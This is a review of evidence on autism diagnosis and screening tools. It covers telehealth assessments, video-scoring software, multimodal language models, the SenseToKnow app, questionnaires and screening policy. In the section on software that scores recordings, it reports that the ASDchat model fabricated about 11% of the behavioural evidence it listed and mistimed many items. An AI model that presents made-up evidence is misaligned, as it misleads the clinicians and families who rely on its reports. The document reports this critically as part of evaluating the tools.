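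No trial has shown that AI training makes clinicians more accurate with real children who may be autistic. Satisfaction and confidence would be poor substitutes for accuracy as outcomes, because the gains in the ECHO trial did little to change practice. A convincing study would give some trainees the software and others the usual course, then have independent experts assess the trainees' next patients, including those the trainees had judged not autistic.

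Even the benefit of ordinary training still needs a better test. Syfrah, a site that tracks clinical trials, lists a study of a planned 300 participants, with a start date of March 2026, that will examine whether children aged 18 to 36 months are evaluated sooner in practices with trained clinicians, and how accurate those clinicians are. Training has yet to change national patterns of diagnosis much. *Pediatric autism identification in primary care from 2013 to 2023* (2026) found that primary care clinicians remained a minority of those who first told families about a child's autism, although their share grew after 2018, especially among Hispanic and low-income families. Children's average age when their families were told stayed at 5.3 years.

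### Deference to software and loss of skill

Experiments in other fields have measured automation bias among clinicians. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice.

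Less experienced clinicians are more easily misled by incorrect AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

A primary care clinician who diagnoses a handful of autistic children a year is more like the inexperienced radiologists than the experienced ones. She also learns about her mistakes slowly, if at all, because no biopsy or scan will later confirm or refute her diagnosis. But the radiologists in that experiment saw the suggestion along with the image, while a clinician using Canvas Dx has interviewed the parent and met the child before the result arrives.

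In the Indiana data, the clinician and the eye tracker disagreed about 54 of the 146 children. Accepting the eye tracker's result every time would have corrected 30 of the clinicians' errors and introduced 24 new ones. Clinicians were right more often when they were certain. Excluding the ten children with two or more positive measures, they were right in 21 of the 27 disagreements in which they were certain and in three of the 17 in which they were not. Clinicians would therefore do well to record both a diagnosis and their level of certainty before looking at the software's result.

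*Confidence of Pediatric Primary Care Clinicians in Autism Screener Score* examines clinicians' confidence in a screening score and in their own diagnostic impressions. The confidence clinicians report may not predict what they do when the score contradicts their impression, and they may also ignore the software altogether. In an Indiana trial, automated prompts raised autism screening in primary care from none of the eligible children to all of them, but doctors responded to only about half of the positive results.

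Loss of skill is harder to study because it develops over months. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous (Budzyń et al., 2025). In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

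The comparison with autism is loose, since those doctors had already performed thousands of colonoscopies and used the AI routinely. Many primary care clinicians have little diagnostic skill in autism to lose, and the greater danger is that they never acquire it. A clinician who starts with Canvas Dx may never learn to run a structured observation, and one who trained on the STAT will get out of practice if the device replaces it. The doctors in the Missouri study needed that skill for the 38 children whose results were indeterminate. A programme that adopts the device could protect the skill by keeping the STAT for some patients and repeating the reliability check every year.

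## Assessment by video, with and without a clinician watching

Families in the Missouri study still travelled an average of 52 miles to see a trained doctor. Video can spare them the journey. A clinician can watch live and guide the parent, watch a recording later, or leave the recording to software. Canvas Dx combines later viewing by human analysts with a scoring algorithm. A clinician on a live call can ask the parent to try a task again, but one watching a recording has to work with whatever the parent filmed. If only software analyzes the recording, nobody may notice that the child was tired or out of view.

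### A clinician guiding the parent live

The TELE-ASD-PEDS, or TAP, is a structured play session for toddlers, which psychologists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee designed for video calls. It takes 15 to 30 minutes. Wagner, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *TELE-ASD-PEDS (TAP) User's Manual*, describe eight tasks that the clinician talks the parent through:

1. Put out some toys and let the child play without direction.
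2. Join in the child's play.
3. Call the child's name when the child is looking away (twice).
4. Point at an object in the room and say "look!" (twice).
5. Start a familiar game, such as peekaboo.
6. Say "ready, set, go!" and roll a ball or release a balloon, then pause to see how the child responds (three times).
7. Hand over a favourite snack or toy in a container the child cannot open, and wait for a request (three times).
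8. Ignore the child during play.

The clinician then rates seven behaviours from 1 (no sign of autism) to 3 (clearly consistent with autism). They are speech and sounds directed at other people, eye contact, unusual vocalisations, repetitive play, repetitive body movements, the combination of gestures with eye contact and speech, and unusual sensory reactions. The total runs from 7 to 21, and 12 or more suggests an increased likelihood of autism. The clinician can also count behaviour seen in the rest of the call, such as repetitive play during the parent interview.

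Wagner and colleagues intend the tool for professionals trained to diagnose autism in toddlers. These professionals should also take a developmental and medical history and interview the parent in detail, because the score does not decide the diagnosis. The developers used software only to design the tool, applying machine learning to records of past assessments to find the features that best separated autistic toddlers from others.

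Clinicians adopted the TAP before anyone had tested it properly. A trial was under way when the pandemic closed clinics in 2020. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study shows autism profiles can be identified early via tele assessment* (2023), the center's psychologists trained 2,000 practitioners within two weeks. The first recommended cutoff, based on 42 children, was 11, and the developers later raised it to 12.

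The trial eventually included 144 toddlers. One clinician assessed each child by video, using either the TAP or a remote version of the STAT, and another then assessed the child in person without knowing the first one's conclusion. They agreed on 133 children (92%), but 132 of the toddlers were autistic, so a clinician who diagnosed autism in every child would have done almost as well. Of the 17 children the remote clinicians judged not autistic, eight were autistic. The remote clinicians also wrongly diagnosed three of the 12 children who were not autistic.

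The families also took the video call at a clinic, where researchers supplied the toys and set up the equipment. During the pandemic, clinicians called families at home instead. UC Davis's *Addressing Disparities in ASD Diagnosis Using a Direct-to-home Telemedicine Tool* describes a later trial of the TAP in homes, planned for 360 toddlers.

### How often remote clinicians are unsure

The best evidence on which children still need an in-person appointment comes from a version of the TAP for ages three to five. In *Use of a Novel Tele-Assessment Tool for the Identification of Autism*, Corona, Weitlauf and colleagues (2025) tested it on 116 children in their homes. The remote clinician also interviewed the parent about the child's development. A different clinician, who did not know the remote clinician's conclusion, then saw the child in person, usually within a month. Remote clinicians chose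 "unsure" for 41% of the children.

| Remote conclusion | Autistic, in person | Not autistic, in person | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 57 | 1 | 58 |
| Not autism | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Unsure | 36 | 11 | 47 |
| All | 96 | 20 | 116 |

When remote clinicians reached a conclusion, it was right for 65 of 69 children (94%). Corona and colleagues also made them choose between autism and no autism for every child, and agreement fell to 82%, slightly below what they would have achieved by diagnosing every child with autism. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the clinician had chosen "unsure" when that option was available, so allowing uncertainty prevented most of the errors.

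Clinicians were unsure about 52% of the children who spoke in longer, flexible phrases, compared with 28% of those who used two-word phrases at most. The session for more talkative children includes conversation, drawing and show-and-tell with the clinician on screen, but it often left the clinician unsure.

A service could accept remote diagnoses of autism and see every other child in person. In this study, that would have spared 58 families the visit and wrongly diagnosed one child with autism. Accepting the negative conclusions as well would have spared only 11 more families and left three autistic children undiagnosed. The case for accepting only the positive conclusions is fairly strong, but it depends on just 20 non-autistic children, so the true rate of wrong diagnoses among such children could be anywhere from near zero to one in four. All the clinicians had also helped to develop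 the tool, and others may be less accurate or less willing to admit doubt.

Clinicians rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Among the children with less speech, they averaged 3.7 for those they correctly diagnosed and 1.6 for those they were unsure about. But they averaged 3.7 for the three talkative children whose autism they missed, higher than for the talkative children they assessed correctly. Three children are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on a remote assessment that rules out autism, even when the clinician is confident.

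*Online autism diagnoses found to be effective* (Danelski, 2026) describes a University of California, Riverside study in which separate teams assessed 39 children online and in person. The online tool for children who spoke in short phrases was highly accurate, while the one for fluent speakers was less consistent. Katherine Meltzoff, who led the study, said that children with subtle signs or ADHD may still need to be assessed in person.

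*Diagnostic certainty during in‐person and telehealth autism evaluations* compares 649 children whom clinicians saw in person before the pandemic with 1,543 whom they assessed by telehealth during it. Clinicians using telehealth were less certain about autism and ADHD. They also assessed children less often for intellectual disability, a possible alternative explanation for a child's difficulties. Some of these differences may come from the pandemic itself, since all the in-person evaluations took place before it.

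### Why ADOS-2 scores do not carry over to video

Many clinicians wanted to keep using the ADOS-2 during the pandemic, with the parent or a screen in place of the examiner. Dow, Holbrook and colleagues (2021), in *The Brief Observation of Symptoms of Autism (BOSA)*, explain why its standard scoring does not work under those conditions. An ADOS-2 examiner holds back to see what the child does alone, then adds help step by step. Parents tend to help straight away, which can hide a difficulty. Some tasks cannot be done over video, so certain behaviours cannot appear. Eye contact may be impossible to judge, because a child who looks at a face on the screen is not looking into the camera. The ADOS-2 cutoffs come from sessions without these problems.

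Dow and colleagues, including the ADOS developer Catherine Lord, instead created the BOSA, a shorter observation with its own cutoffs. The person interacts with a parent or clinician for 12 to 14 minutes, with new toys, games or topics every two to four minutes. There are four versions, for different ages and levels of speech. An ADOS-trained clinician watches live or on video, codes the behaviour using ADOS-2 definitions, then converts each code to "present" or "absent" and counts the signs present. Families receive standard toys because early tests showed that using whatever was at home changed how children played.

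The study by Dow and colleagues used 453 observations of 307 people. Sensitivity was 96% and specificity 83% among toddlers, but 86% and 70% among fluent children. The figures for adults and older teenagers are unclear because the paper gives 91% and 100% in its text but 98% and 93% in a table. The researchers chose the cutoffs using the same people on whom they measured accuracy, and most of the non-autistic participants had no developmental condition, both of which make a test look more accurate.

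The study is also weak evidence about video, because only 20 sessions took place by telehealth. In 46 cases, the same person did the BOSA with a parent and with a clinician. The two total scores were identical in 23% of these cases and within three points in 86%. A three-point difference can move a toddler from the lowest range of concern to the highest.

*Autism Assessment From Home*, a pilot study of another remote observation, included 30 children aged one to 16. Remote scores correlated strongly with ADOS-2 scores (0.75), but the two instruments put only 72% of the children in the same category. The remote observation matched the researchers' diagnosis for 83%.

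### A clinician reviewing recordings later

A live call still requires the clinician and the family to be free at the same time. The Naturalistic Observation Diagnostic Assessment (NODA) avoids this by having parents record their child with a phone app. *Use of telehealth for facilitating the diagnostic assessment of Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes four situations that parents film: a family meal, the child playing with other people, the child playing alone, and any behaviour that worries the parents. The app gives instructions and a sample video for each, because parents often do not know what a diagnostician needs to see.

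The clinician watches the clips on a website, which also holds the child's developmental history. She tags behaviours such as a lack of eye contact, and the software files each tag under the matching DSM-5 criterion. She can ask for more recordings or share the case with a colleague, and she makes the diagnosis herself.

The published evidence on NODA has a serious gap. *A scoping review of telehealth diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* describes one early test that involved only five children. Dow and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had yet tested how well NODA distinguishes autism from other developmental delays, which is the hardest part of diagnosis.

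The same scoping review includes a study that gives a rough idea of how accurately clinicians can diagnose autism from recordings. Parents of 40 children sent in videos, and the remote diagnosis matched the in-person one for 33 of the children (82.5%). Clinicians identified 21 of the 23 autistic children but wrongly diagnosed autism in five of the other 17, a specificity of 71%. The review gives the specificity as 85.7%, but that figure is the negative predictive value. A false positive rate of nearly one in three is too high for a diagnosis based on recordings alone, but the recordings could still help a clinician prepare for an appointment or decide which children to see first.

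### Software that scores the recording

Reviewing videos still takes a clinician's time, so researchers have tried to automate it. They usually summarise the software's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of autistic children the software correctly flags against the share of non-autistic children it wrongly flags, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen autistic child a higher score than a randomly chosen non-autistic child. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. Because the AUC covers every possible cutoff, it does not show how likely a particular result is to be right.

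Rasool (2026) reported on 100 home videos, half showing autistic children. Software labelled the child's facial expression in each frame as one of seven emotions and estimated how likely the label was to be right. When this estimate fell below a threshold, or the software could not read the face, a vetted online worker's annotation replaced the label. The AUC was 0.54 for the software alone, barely better than guessing, and 0.76 with the workers' annotations.

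At the strictest threshold, the workers labelled 597 of 1,000 frames, yet sensitivity was only 66%. Rasool calls the findings exploratory and says they do not isolate the effect of the human annotations. The dataset was small and contained only high-quality videos, and none of the comparison children had a developmental condition. The poor result for software alone came from a narrow method that relies on facial expressions, so it is little evidence of how software that follows the whole scene would perform.

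Multimodal language models, which process video, sound and text together, do considerably better. In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 short videos in which clinicians had rated 30 behaviours, then tested it on 99 other children. Training raised the model's average agreement with the clinicians' ratings from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.56. "Clinician-grade" is still a generous description, since the paper gives 0.60 as the usual threshold for substantial agreement.

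When the researchers asked the trained model directly whether each child was autistic, it identified 31 of 49 autistic children, compared with 16 before training. It also wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 other children, up from 6. Feeding its 30 ratings into a conventional classifier worked better, with an accuracy of 77% and an AUC of 0.86.

Clinicians who gave their own overall impression from the same clips were right about 70% of the time. The model matched the accuracy of clinicians who had only a minute or two of video, much less information than a full assessment provides. This suggests that the short clips limit accuracy as much as the software does. The test group included no children with other developmental conditions, although 117 of the 400 training videos showed such children. Dennis Wall, Cognoa's founder, is a co-author.

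Larger studies have had similar or better results. Honarmand and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.83 in a study of 510 children whose parents followed a set filming protocol, and an AUC of 0.94 in a study of 1,242 children that used a mobile system to identify those at high risk.

In *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the problem that clinics face. Their model, ASDchat, analyses five to ten minutes of structured play and conversation. They trained and tested it on 1,035 people aged 3 to 18 at 27 sites in China, including 315 with other conditions such as ADHD or intellectual disability. All the recordings used standard lighting and camera positions, unlike ordinary home videos.

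| System | Autistic children compared with | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rasool, software alone | Neurotypical children | 0.54 |
| Rasool, with human annotation | Neurotypical children | 0.76 |
| Honarmand and colleagues | Neurotypical children | 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues | Typically developing children | 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues | All non-autistic children | 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues | Children with other developmental conditions | 0.72 |

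ASDchat's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.72 when typically developing children are excluded. At 0.72, the model gives the non-autistic child the higher score in 28 of every 100 pairs of one autistic and one non-autistic child. The lower figure matters most for diagnosis, because most of the non-autistic children in Cognoa's trial had another developmental condition. The higher figures would be more relevant to screening the general population of children, but that use would need its own trial.

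Some of the weakness may be temporary. When Chen and colleagues built the same system on an older version of its underlying language model, the AUC against typically developing children was 0.86 instead of 0.95. ASDchat also counts conversational turns and measures speaking time but does not analyze what children say. An autistic child who speaks fluently may reveal more through the content of a conversation than through its rhythm.

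ASDchat may be more useful for finding evidence than for scoring children. It lists behaviours that count for and against autism and gives the time of each in the recording, so a clinician can check them. But in a test on 100 new recordings, it placed behaviours at the right moment only about 53% of the time, and about 11% of its evidence was fabricated, so a clinician would have to watch the clips rather than rely on the list.

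### What distance costs and what it gains

Even an expert on a live call gets less information than one in the room. She cannot take over a task when the parent gives too much help, or try a different toy to see whether a skill is just emerging. She also cannot do a physical examination, which may reveal signs of a genetic condition. *Families' and clinicians' experiences with telehealth assessments for autism*, a systematic review, lists this among clinicians' concerns, along with distractions at home and technical problems. In one study it covers, 77% of clinicians said there were cases they could not decide remotely.

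A poor connection can hide behaviour that a clinician needs to see. Kolar, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth autism evaluation under suboptimal network conditions*, added one-second freezes to BOSA videos of ten children and gave them to four psychologists who did not know about the changes. Four items were much more likely than the rest to be impossible to score: spontaneous attempts to share attention, coordination of gaze with other behaviour, immediate repetition of other people's words, and stereotyped language. Total scores remained fairly stable, but ten children are too few to show that diagnoses would be equally stable. The experiment may also exaggerate the loss of speech, because the freezes cut the sound too, whereas video-call software prioritises sound.

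The families who have most trouble reaching a clinic may also have most trouble with a video assessment. Corona and colleagues accepted only families with enough English to follow the instructions and a device that could run Zoom, so their results do not show how well the method works through an interpreter or when a parent is holding a phone with a weak signal. Dow and colleagues suggest that clinics lend devices, post toys or offer a room at a local community site. Each of these adds cost, and families would still have to travel to the community site.

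Video assessment still has substantial benefits. Meltzoff points out that many families live two hours from an autism clinic. Video also lets clinicians see the child at home with familiar people and toys, and more of the family can take part. In Corona and colleagues' study, 90% of parents said they would recommend the assessment, but only 52% said it was "very true" that the activities brought out the behaviours that concerned them. A clinician watching a child at home may therefore still not see what the parent sees.

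### Guidance on remote diagnosis

In-person evaluation is still the norm in the United States, and the CMS toolkit for Medicaid programmes also recommends it over a short telehealth assessment. The video assessments in Vanderbilt's toddler trial averaged 39 minutes, so they would probably not meet the toolkit's recommendations unless the clinician added much more.

The TAP's developers are more permissive. Wagner and colleagues accept it as part of a diagnostic evaluation if a qualified clinician also takes a full history and weighs all the evidence. They advise relying on clinical judgement more than the score for children who:

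- are over three or not yet walking
- have a hearing or visual impairment or another complicating medical condition
- have a complex history of trauma
- do not live with a familiar caregiver

Corona and colleagues write that any remote assessment service needs a clear plan for children whose diagnosis remains uncertain. Dow and colleagues say that nobody should diagnose autism from a BOSA score alone.

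The accuracy studies suggest that a remote diagnosis is reasonable for a young child with little speech and clear signs, if an expert watches live and interviews the parent. If the expert judges the child not autistic or is unsure, the child should have an in-person assessment. The evidence does not yet support diagnosing autism or ruling it out from recordings that only software has analysed.

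## SenseToKnow and screening in routine child health visits

Software that cannot diagnose autism from a recording may still be good enough to screen for it, which means identifying children who need an assessment. Clinicians screen every child of a certain age, usually when nobody has raised a concern, whereas children referred to a specialist already have signs that worried someone. Only about one child in 31 at a routine check-up is autistic, so even a fairly accurate test produces more false positives than true positives.

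American paediatricians usually screen toddlers with a parent questionnaire, the M-CHAT-R/F. SenseToKnow, an app developed at Duke University, instead films a toddler's reactions to short videos. Its developers tested it as a screening tool, but one of them now describes it as a future diagnostic tool.

### The M-CHAT-R/F questionnaire

The M-CHAT-R/F, short for Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, Revised with Follow-Up, has two stages. A parent first answers 20 yes-or-no questions about communication, shared attention, repetitive movements and pretend play, which takes five to ten minutes. If the answers raise concern, a clinician goes back over them with the parent in a follow-up interview. The child needs a full assessment only if the concern remains.

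The questionnaire did fairly well in research. In two large American trials of this version and an earlier one, about half of the positive results were correct, according to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016). In one trial, almost all the children whom clinicians assessed and found not to be autistic had another developmental delay. But the trials gave no figures for specificity or negative predictive value, and researchers cannot tell how many autistic children a test misses without following up the children who screened negative.

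Later studies in ordinary practices measured how many autistic children the questionnaire misses. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway for children* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026), a review in *Pediatric Investigation*, describes two large studies of earlier versions. Among 25,999 toddlers in one network, the questionnaire flagged only 38.8% of those later diagnosed with autism, and 14.6% of positive results were correct. Among 36,233 toddlers in another, the figures were 33.1% and 17.8%.

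One reason is that clinicians in the second network routinely skipped the follow-up interview, which is meant to rule out false alarms. Another is that some children's signs become obvious only later, so a single check at 18 months will miss them however good the test is. An Australian programme that checked children repeatedly between 12 and 24 months identified 61.5% of the autistic children. Adding a check at 42 months raised this to an estimated 96.1%.

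Autistic children who screened positive in the second American network received a diagnosis at 38.5 months on average, ten months earlier than those who did not. Screening probably explains some of this difference, but children with clearer signs are more likely both to screen positive and to get an early diagnosis even without screening.

### What SenseToKnow measures

An earlier screening test tracked only whether toddlers preferred to look at people or objects. It correctly cleared 98% of non-autistic children but found just 17% of autistic ones. In response, Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, combined several kinds of behaviour in one ten-minute test. The toddler sits on a parent's lap about 60 centimetres from an iPad, watches the videos and then plays a game. From the camera and touchscreen, the software calculates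 23 measures:

- **Gaze:** how much the child looks at a person on one side of the screen instead of objects on the other, and whether the child's gaze follows two people taking turns to talk
- **Attention:** how much of the time the child faces the screen, and how often the child blinks
- **Facial expression:** how complex the movements of the eyebrows and mouth are
- **Head movement:** how much the head moves, how sharply and in how complex a pattern
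- **Response to name:** how often and how quickly the child turns when an examiner standing behind calls the child's name, three times in all
- **Touch:** how accurately and forcefully the child pops bubbles in the game

Facing the screen and looking at people contributed most to the predictions, followed by the delay in responding to a name. None of the measures covers restricted or repetitive behaviour, although the DSM-5 requires at least two types of such behaviour for a diagnosis.

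The app reports a quality score, based on how many of the measures it captured and how much each one matters. If this score is low, the clinician should repeat the test. The app also reports a confidence score. Its algorithm uses boosted decision trees, like the one in Canvas Dx, and the developers trained 1,000 versions of it on different splits of the data. The confidence score is the share of versions that classify the child as autistic. A result counts as conclusive if at least 80% of the versions agree that the child is autistic or that the child is not.

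This score measures how stable the prediction is, but a doctor could easily take it for the probability that the child is autistic. All the versions can make the same wrong prediction because they use the same measures and overlapping groups of children. Of the 68 children in the 2023 study who had a conclusive positive result in the comparison of autistic with typically developing toddlers, only 36 were autistic.

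### The 2023 primary care study

Perochon and colleagues tested the app at four Duke clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. They approached 754 families at routine check-ups, and 475 toddlers aged 17 to 36 months completed the study. Of these, 49 were autistic, 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism, and the researchers classed the other 328 as neurotypical.

The app flagged 43 of the 49 autistic toddlers, a sensitivity of 87.8%, and cleared 265 of the 328 neurotypical ones, a specificity of 80.8%. Of its positive results, 40.6% were correct (the positive predictive value). These figures exclude the 98 children with delays, whom a paediatrician would also have to screen. When the researchers included them, sensitivity fell to 81.6% and the positive predictive value to 32.5%, while specificity barely changed. The app had more difficulty telling autism from delay, and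 wrongly flagged about a quarter of the children with delays.

Perochon and colleagues contrast the app's positive predictive value of 40.6% with the M-CHAT-R/F questionnaire's 14.6% in routine care. The comparison is misleading because 13% of the children in the app's sample were autistic, a far higher share than in the questionnaire's. When the researchers adjusted for a population in which 2% of children are autistic, the app's value fell to 8.8%, below the questionnaire's. The app's advantage may be in sensitivity, since it flagged all nine autistic toddlers who had screened negative on the M-CHAT-R/F.

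Using the app and questionnaire together raised sensitivity to 91.8%, specificity to 92.1% and positive predictive value to 63.4% (19.7% after the same adjustment). (The paper's text swaps the sensitivity and specificity, but its table gives them correctly.) These results overstate the questionnaire's accuracy because toddlers who screened negative on it had a full assessment only if a parent or doctor was worried. The researchers classed the rest as neurotypical unless their medical records showed a relevant diagnosis by age four. The questionnaire result therefore affected which children were classed as autistic, and any autistic child missed at every stage would be counted as a correct negative.

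The app also wrongly flagged 13 of 28 neurotypical Black toddlers, compared with 44 of 255 white ones. The group of Black toddlers is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Perochon and colleagues report the gap and call for larger studies. Yet in Duke University's *Closing the Gap in Autism Screening and Care Through Interdisciplinary Innovation*, project co-leader Geraldine Dawson says the study found no discrepancy in accuracy across racial and ethnic groups. Her statement holds for sensitivity but not for false positives, which were more than twice as common among neurotypical Black toddlers as among white ones.

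### Testing at home

Parents can also run the app on their own phone or tablet. Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues tested this with 620 children, 188 of whom later received an autism diagnosis (*Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers*, 2024). Another paper from the group, *Large-scale Validation of a Scalable and Portable Behavioral Digital Screening Tool* (2024), covers 1,052 toddlers tested in clinics or at home.

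The table's last column shows the estimated share of positive results that would be correct if one in 31 toddlers were autistic, the rate among American eight-year-olds.

| Test and comparison | Autistic children in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct positives in the study | Correct positives at one in 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, neurotypical children only | 13% | 87.8% | 80.8% | 40.6% | 13% |
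| Clinic, all non-autistic children | 10% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 32.5% | 12% |
| Clinic, app with M-CHAT-R/F, neurotypical children only | 13% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 63.4% | 28% |
| Clinic or home | 21% | 86.0% | 91.0% | 71% | 24% |
| Home | 30% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 29% |

The home study's positive predictive value was 84.3%, about twice the clinic study's 40.6%, but much of the difference comes from its higher share of autistic children. Specificity also improved, from about 81% to 93%, which matters a great deal in screening. It is uncertain whether specificity would stay that high among toddlers whose parents have no concerns, because three in ten children in the home study were autistic, far more than at an ordinary check-up.

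The team has since run a study for the FDA that avoids one weakness of the clinic trial. Dawson describes a plan to enrol 150 autistic and 200 non-autistic children, have parents give the test at home and then have experts assess every child. Three smaller studies test whether the app's results are repeatable and whether people can use it correctly.

### Children who also have ADHD

ADHD often accompanies autism and can delay its diagnosis. Lord and Wilson had also suggested in a commentary that SenseToKnow might detect developmental differences in general rather than autism specifically. *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* (Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in 183 children aged three to eight, of whom 53 had autism, 48 had ADHD, 41 had both and 41 had neither.

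After correction for the number of comparisons, autism was associated with 21 of the app's 23 measures and ADHD with none. No measure differed between autistic children with ADHD and those without it. Children with ADHD alone differed from neurotypical children mainly while watching videos without people, whereas autistic children also responded differently to videos of people.

This is a good reason to think ADHD does not hide the behaviour the app records. It doesn't fully answer Lord and Wilson, because the autistic children without ADHD had a much lower average developmental score than the children with ADHD alone (83 versus 108). Aikat and colleagues adjusted for age but not for developmental level, so some of the apparent effect of autism could come from general delay.

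Differences between group averages are also of little use in assessing one child. Autistic children's gaze followed a conversation less closely than that of children with ADHD, with average correlations of 0.31 and 0.47, but the scores overlapped widely. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen autistic child would score lower than a randomly chosen child with ADHD about 73% of the time. Combining many measures should work better, but the study did not test how well the app could classify individual children.

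Ninety-four children took the test more than once, usually about a week apart. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between sessions, the measures of facing the screen scored 0.71 and 0.74. The share of time spent looking at people scored only 0.43, and the delay in responding to a name 0.28. These last two measures were among the strongest predictors in toddlers. If they are equally unstable at that age, a child near the cutoff could get a different result the following week.

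### A screening tool or a diagnostic one

Aikat and colleagues state that their study was "not designed or powered for individual-level diagnostic classification". They call it an open question whether the app can distinguish autistic children from those with ADHD or neurotypical development.

The university's announcement makes much stronger claims. Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* says the study demonstrated that SenseToKnow "reliably identifies autism" in children who also have ADHD. In it, Guillermo Sapiro, who co-led the research and moved from Duke to Princeton in 2024, says the team can detect autism with ADHD. The announcement also describes two questionnaires as standard diagnostic tools that the team used to check the app's accuracy, but one of them measures everyday skills, and Aikat and colleagues decline to treat the correlations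 with either as validation. The announcement does say later that the study was not designed for individual diagnoses.

The Duke Center for Autism and Brain Development's *Screening App Identifies Autism-Associated Behaviors in Children With and Without Co-Occurring ADHD* stays closer to the paper and calls SenseToKnow a screening app, but it anticipates larger studies that would let clinicians use the app as a "stand-alone diagnostic tool". The FDA's rules for autism diagnosis aids require a label stating that the device is not intended for use as a stand-alone diagnostic tool.

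Sapiro says the team is working with the FDA to develop SenseToKnow as a diagnostic tool, which clinicians would use first and explain to families. Dawson describes a prescription test that would help paediatricians, but still calls it screening. The choice of word matters for the child because a positive screen leads to an assessment, whereas a positive result from a diagnostic aid may count as part of one.

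The FDA study fits the second use better. About 43% of its planned participants are autistic, a proportion closer to that of a specialist clinic than a routine check-up. The FDA could reasonably authorise the app on such evidence for children whose development has already raised concern. If paediatricians then gave it to every two-year-old, most positive results would be wrong at any of the accuracy levels published so far.

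### Whether to screen every toddler

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends screening all children for autism at 18 and 24 months, alongside regular monitoring of their development. However, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that assesses preventive care, concluded in 2016 that there was insufficient evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening children aged 18 to 30 months when nobody has raised a concern. It is now updating that statement.

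The Task Force accepts that screening tests can detect autism but doubts whether finding autistic children early improves their lives, because no study had followed the outcomes of children identified through screening. In three of four trials of intensive early therapy from trained clinicians, cognitive scores improved by 11 to 16 points compared with other care. But clinicians had referred the children in those trials because of existing concerns, and many were older and had more severe difficulties than the children a screening programme would find.

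Many parents and clinicians objected to a draft of the statement. Some thought it advised against screening, and others asked why evidence of accurate tests and effective treatment was not enough. The panel replied that it was recommending neither for nor against screening, and that doctors should listen to parents' concerns and follow them up with validated tools. It judged the harms small, but warned that a positive result can cause anxiety, especially if the family has to wait for a proper assessment.

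Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a more recent evidence review that reaches a similarly cautious conclusion, and the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend universal screening either. The Academy's policy is defensible because the known harms are small, but settling the disagreement would take a trial comparing children's later development in areas with and without routine screening, not a more accurate app. The Task Force suggests running such a trial where few doctors currently screen.

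### After a positive screen

A positive result helps a child only if someone acts on it. The Transmitter's *Positive screen for autism often does not spur further evaluation* describes a study in which doctors at 54 Texas practices screened 93% of 13,417 toddlers. Kurmashev and Karaieva report that only 31% of the children who screened positive in that study got a referral to a specialist. In another large study, 40.2% of children with a positive screen received at least one recommended referral, and 3.7% received every recommended referral.

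In Texas, 18% of children who screened positive later received an autism diagnosis, but 59% received a different developmental diagnosis, and doctors offered many of them treatment for it. Robin Kochel, the lead investigator, thought doctors were more comfortable diagnosing those other conditions than evaluating a child for autism. An autistic child with a language delay could therefore get speech therapy without being evaluated for autism.

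Diagnosis comes slowly. The Transmitter's *Average autism diagnosis delayed by more than two years* reports on the health records of 1,915 autistic children, who received their diagnosis almost 27 months after their first developmental screening on average. Poor follow-up is probably not responsible for the whole delay, since many of those children may have screened negative the first time. But better follow-up could matter more than a better test, as a rough calculation shows:

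| Change | Autistic toddlers referred, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None: questionnaire finds 39, doctors refer 31% of them | 12 |
| Replace the questionnaire with a test that finds 88 | 27 |
| Keep the questionnaire, refer every child who screens positive | 39 |

The calculation combines figures from different places and assumes that doctors refer autistic children no more often than others who screen positive. Kurmashev and Karaieva avoid combining such studies for this reason. Still, the last two rows would switch order only if doctors were much more likely to refer autistic children than others who screen positive.

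### How better screening can lengthen the wait

Finding more autistic children requires more assessments, and false positives add to the number. Suppose doctors screened 10,000 toddlers, about 320 of them autistic, and referred every positive result. If the questionnaire had the sensitivity and specificity measured in the first American network, doctors using it would refer about 610 children, 125 of them autistic. If SenseToKnow performed as it did at the Duke clinics, doctors using it would refer about 2,140 children, 283 of them autistic. Specialists would see more than three times as many children, and only about one in ten of the extra children would be autistic.

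If the app performed as well as it did in the home study, it would refer about 920 children for assessment, 268 of them autistic. That is a much better trade-off, because nearly half of the extra assessments would lead to an autism diagnosis, but referrals would still rise by half. Without more clinicians, all children would wait longer, including those whose signs were obvious before any screening.

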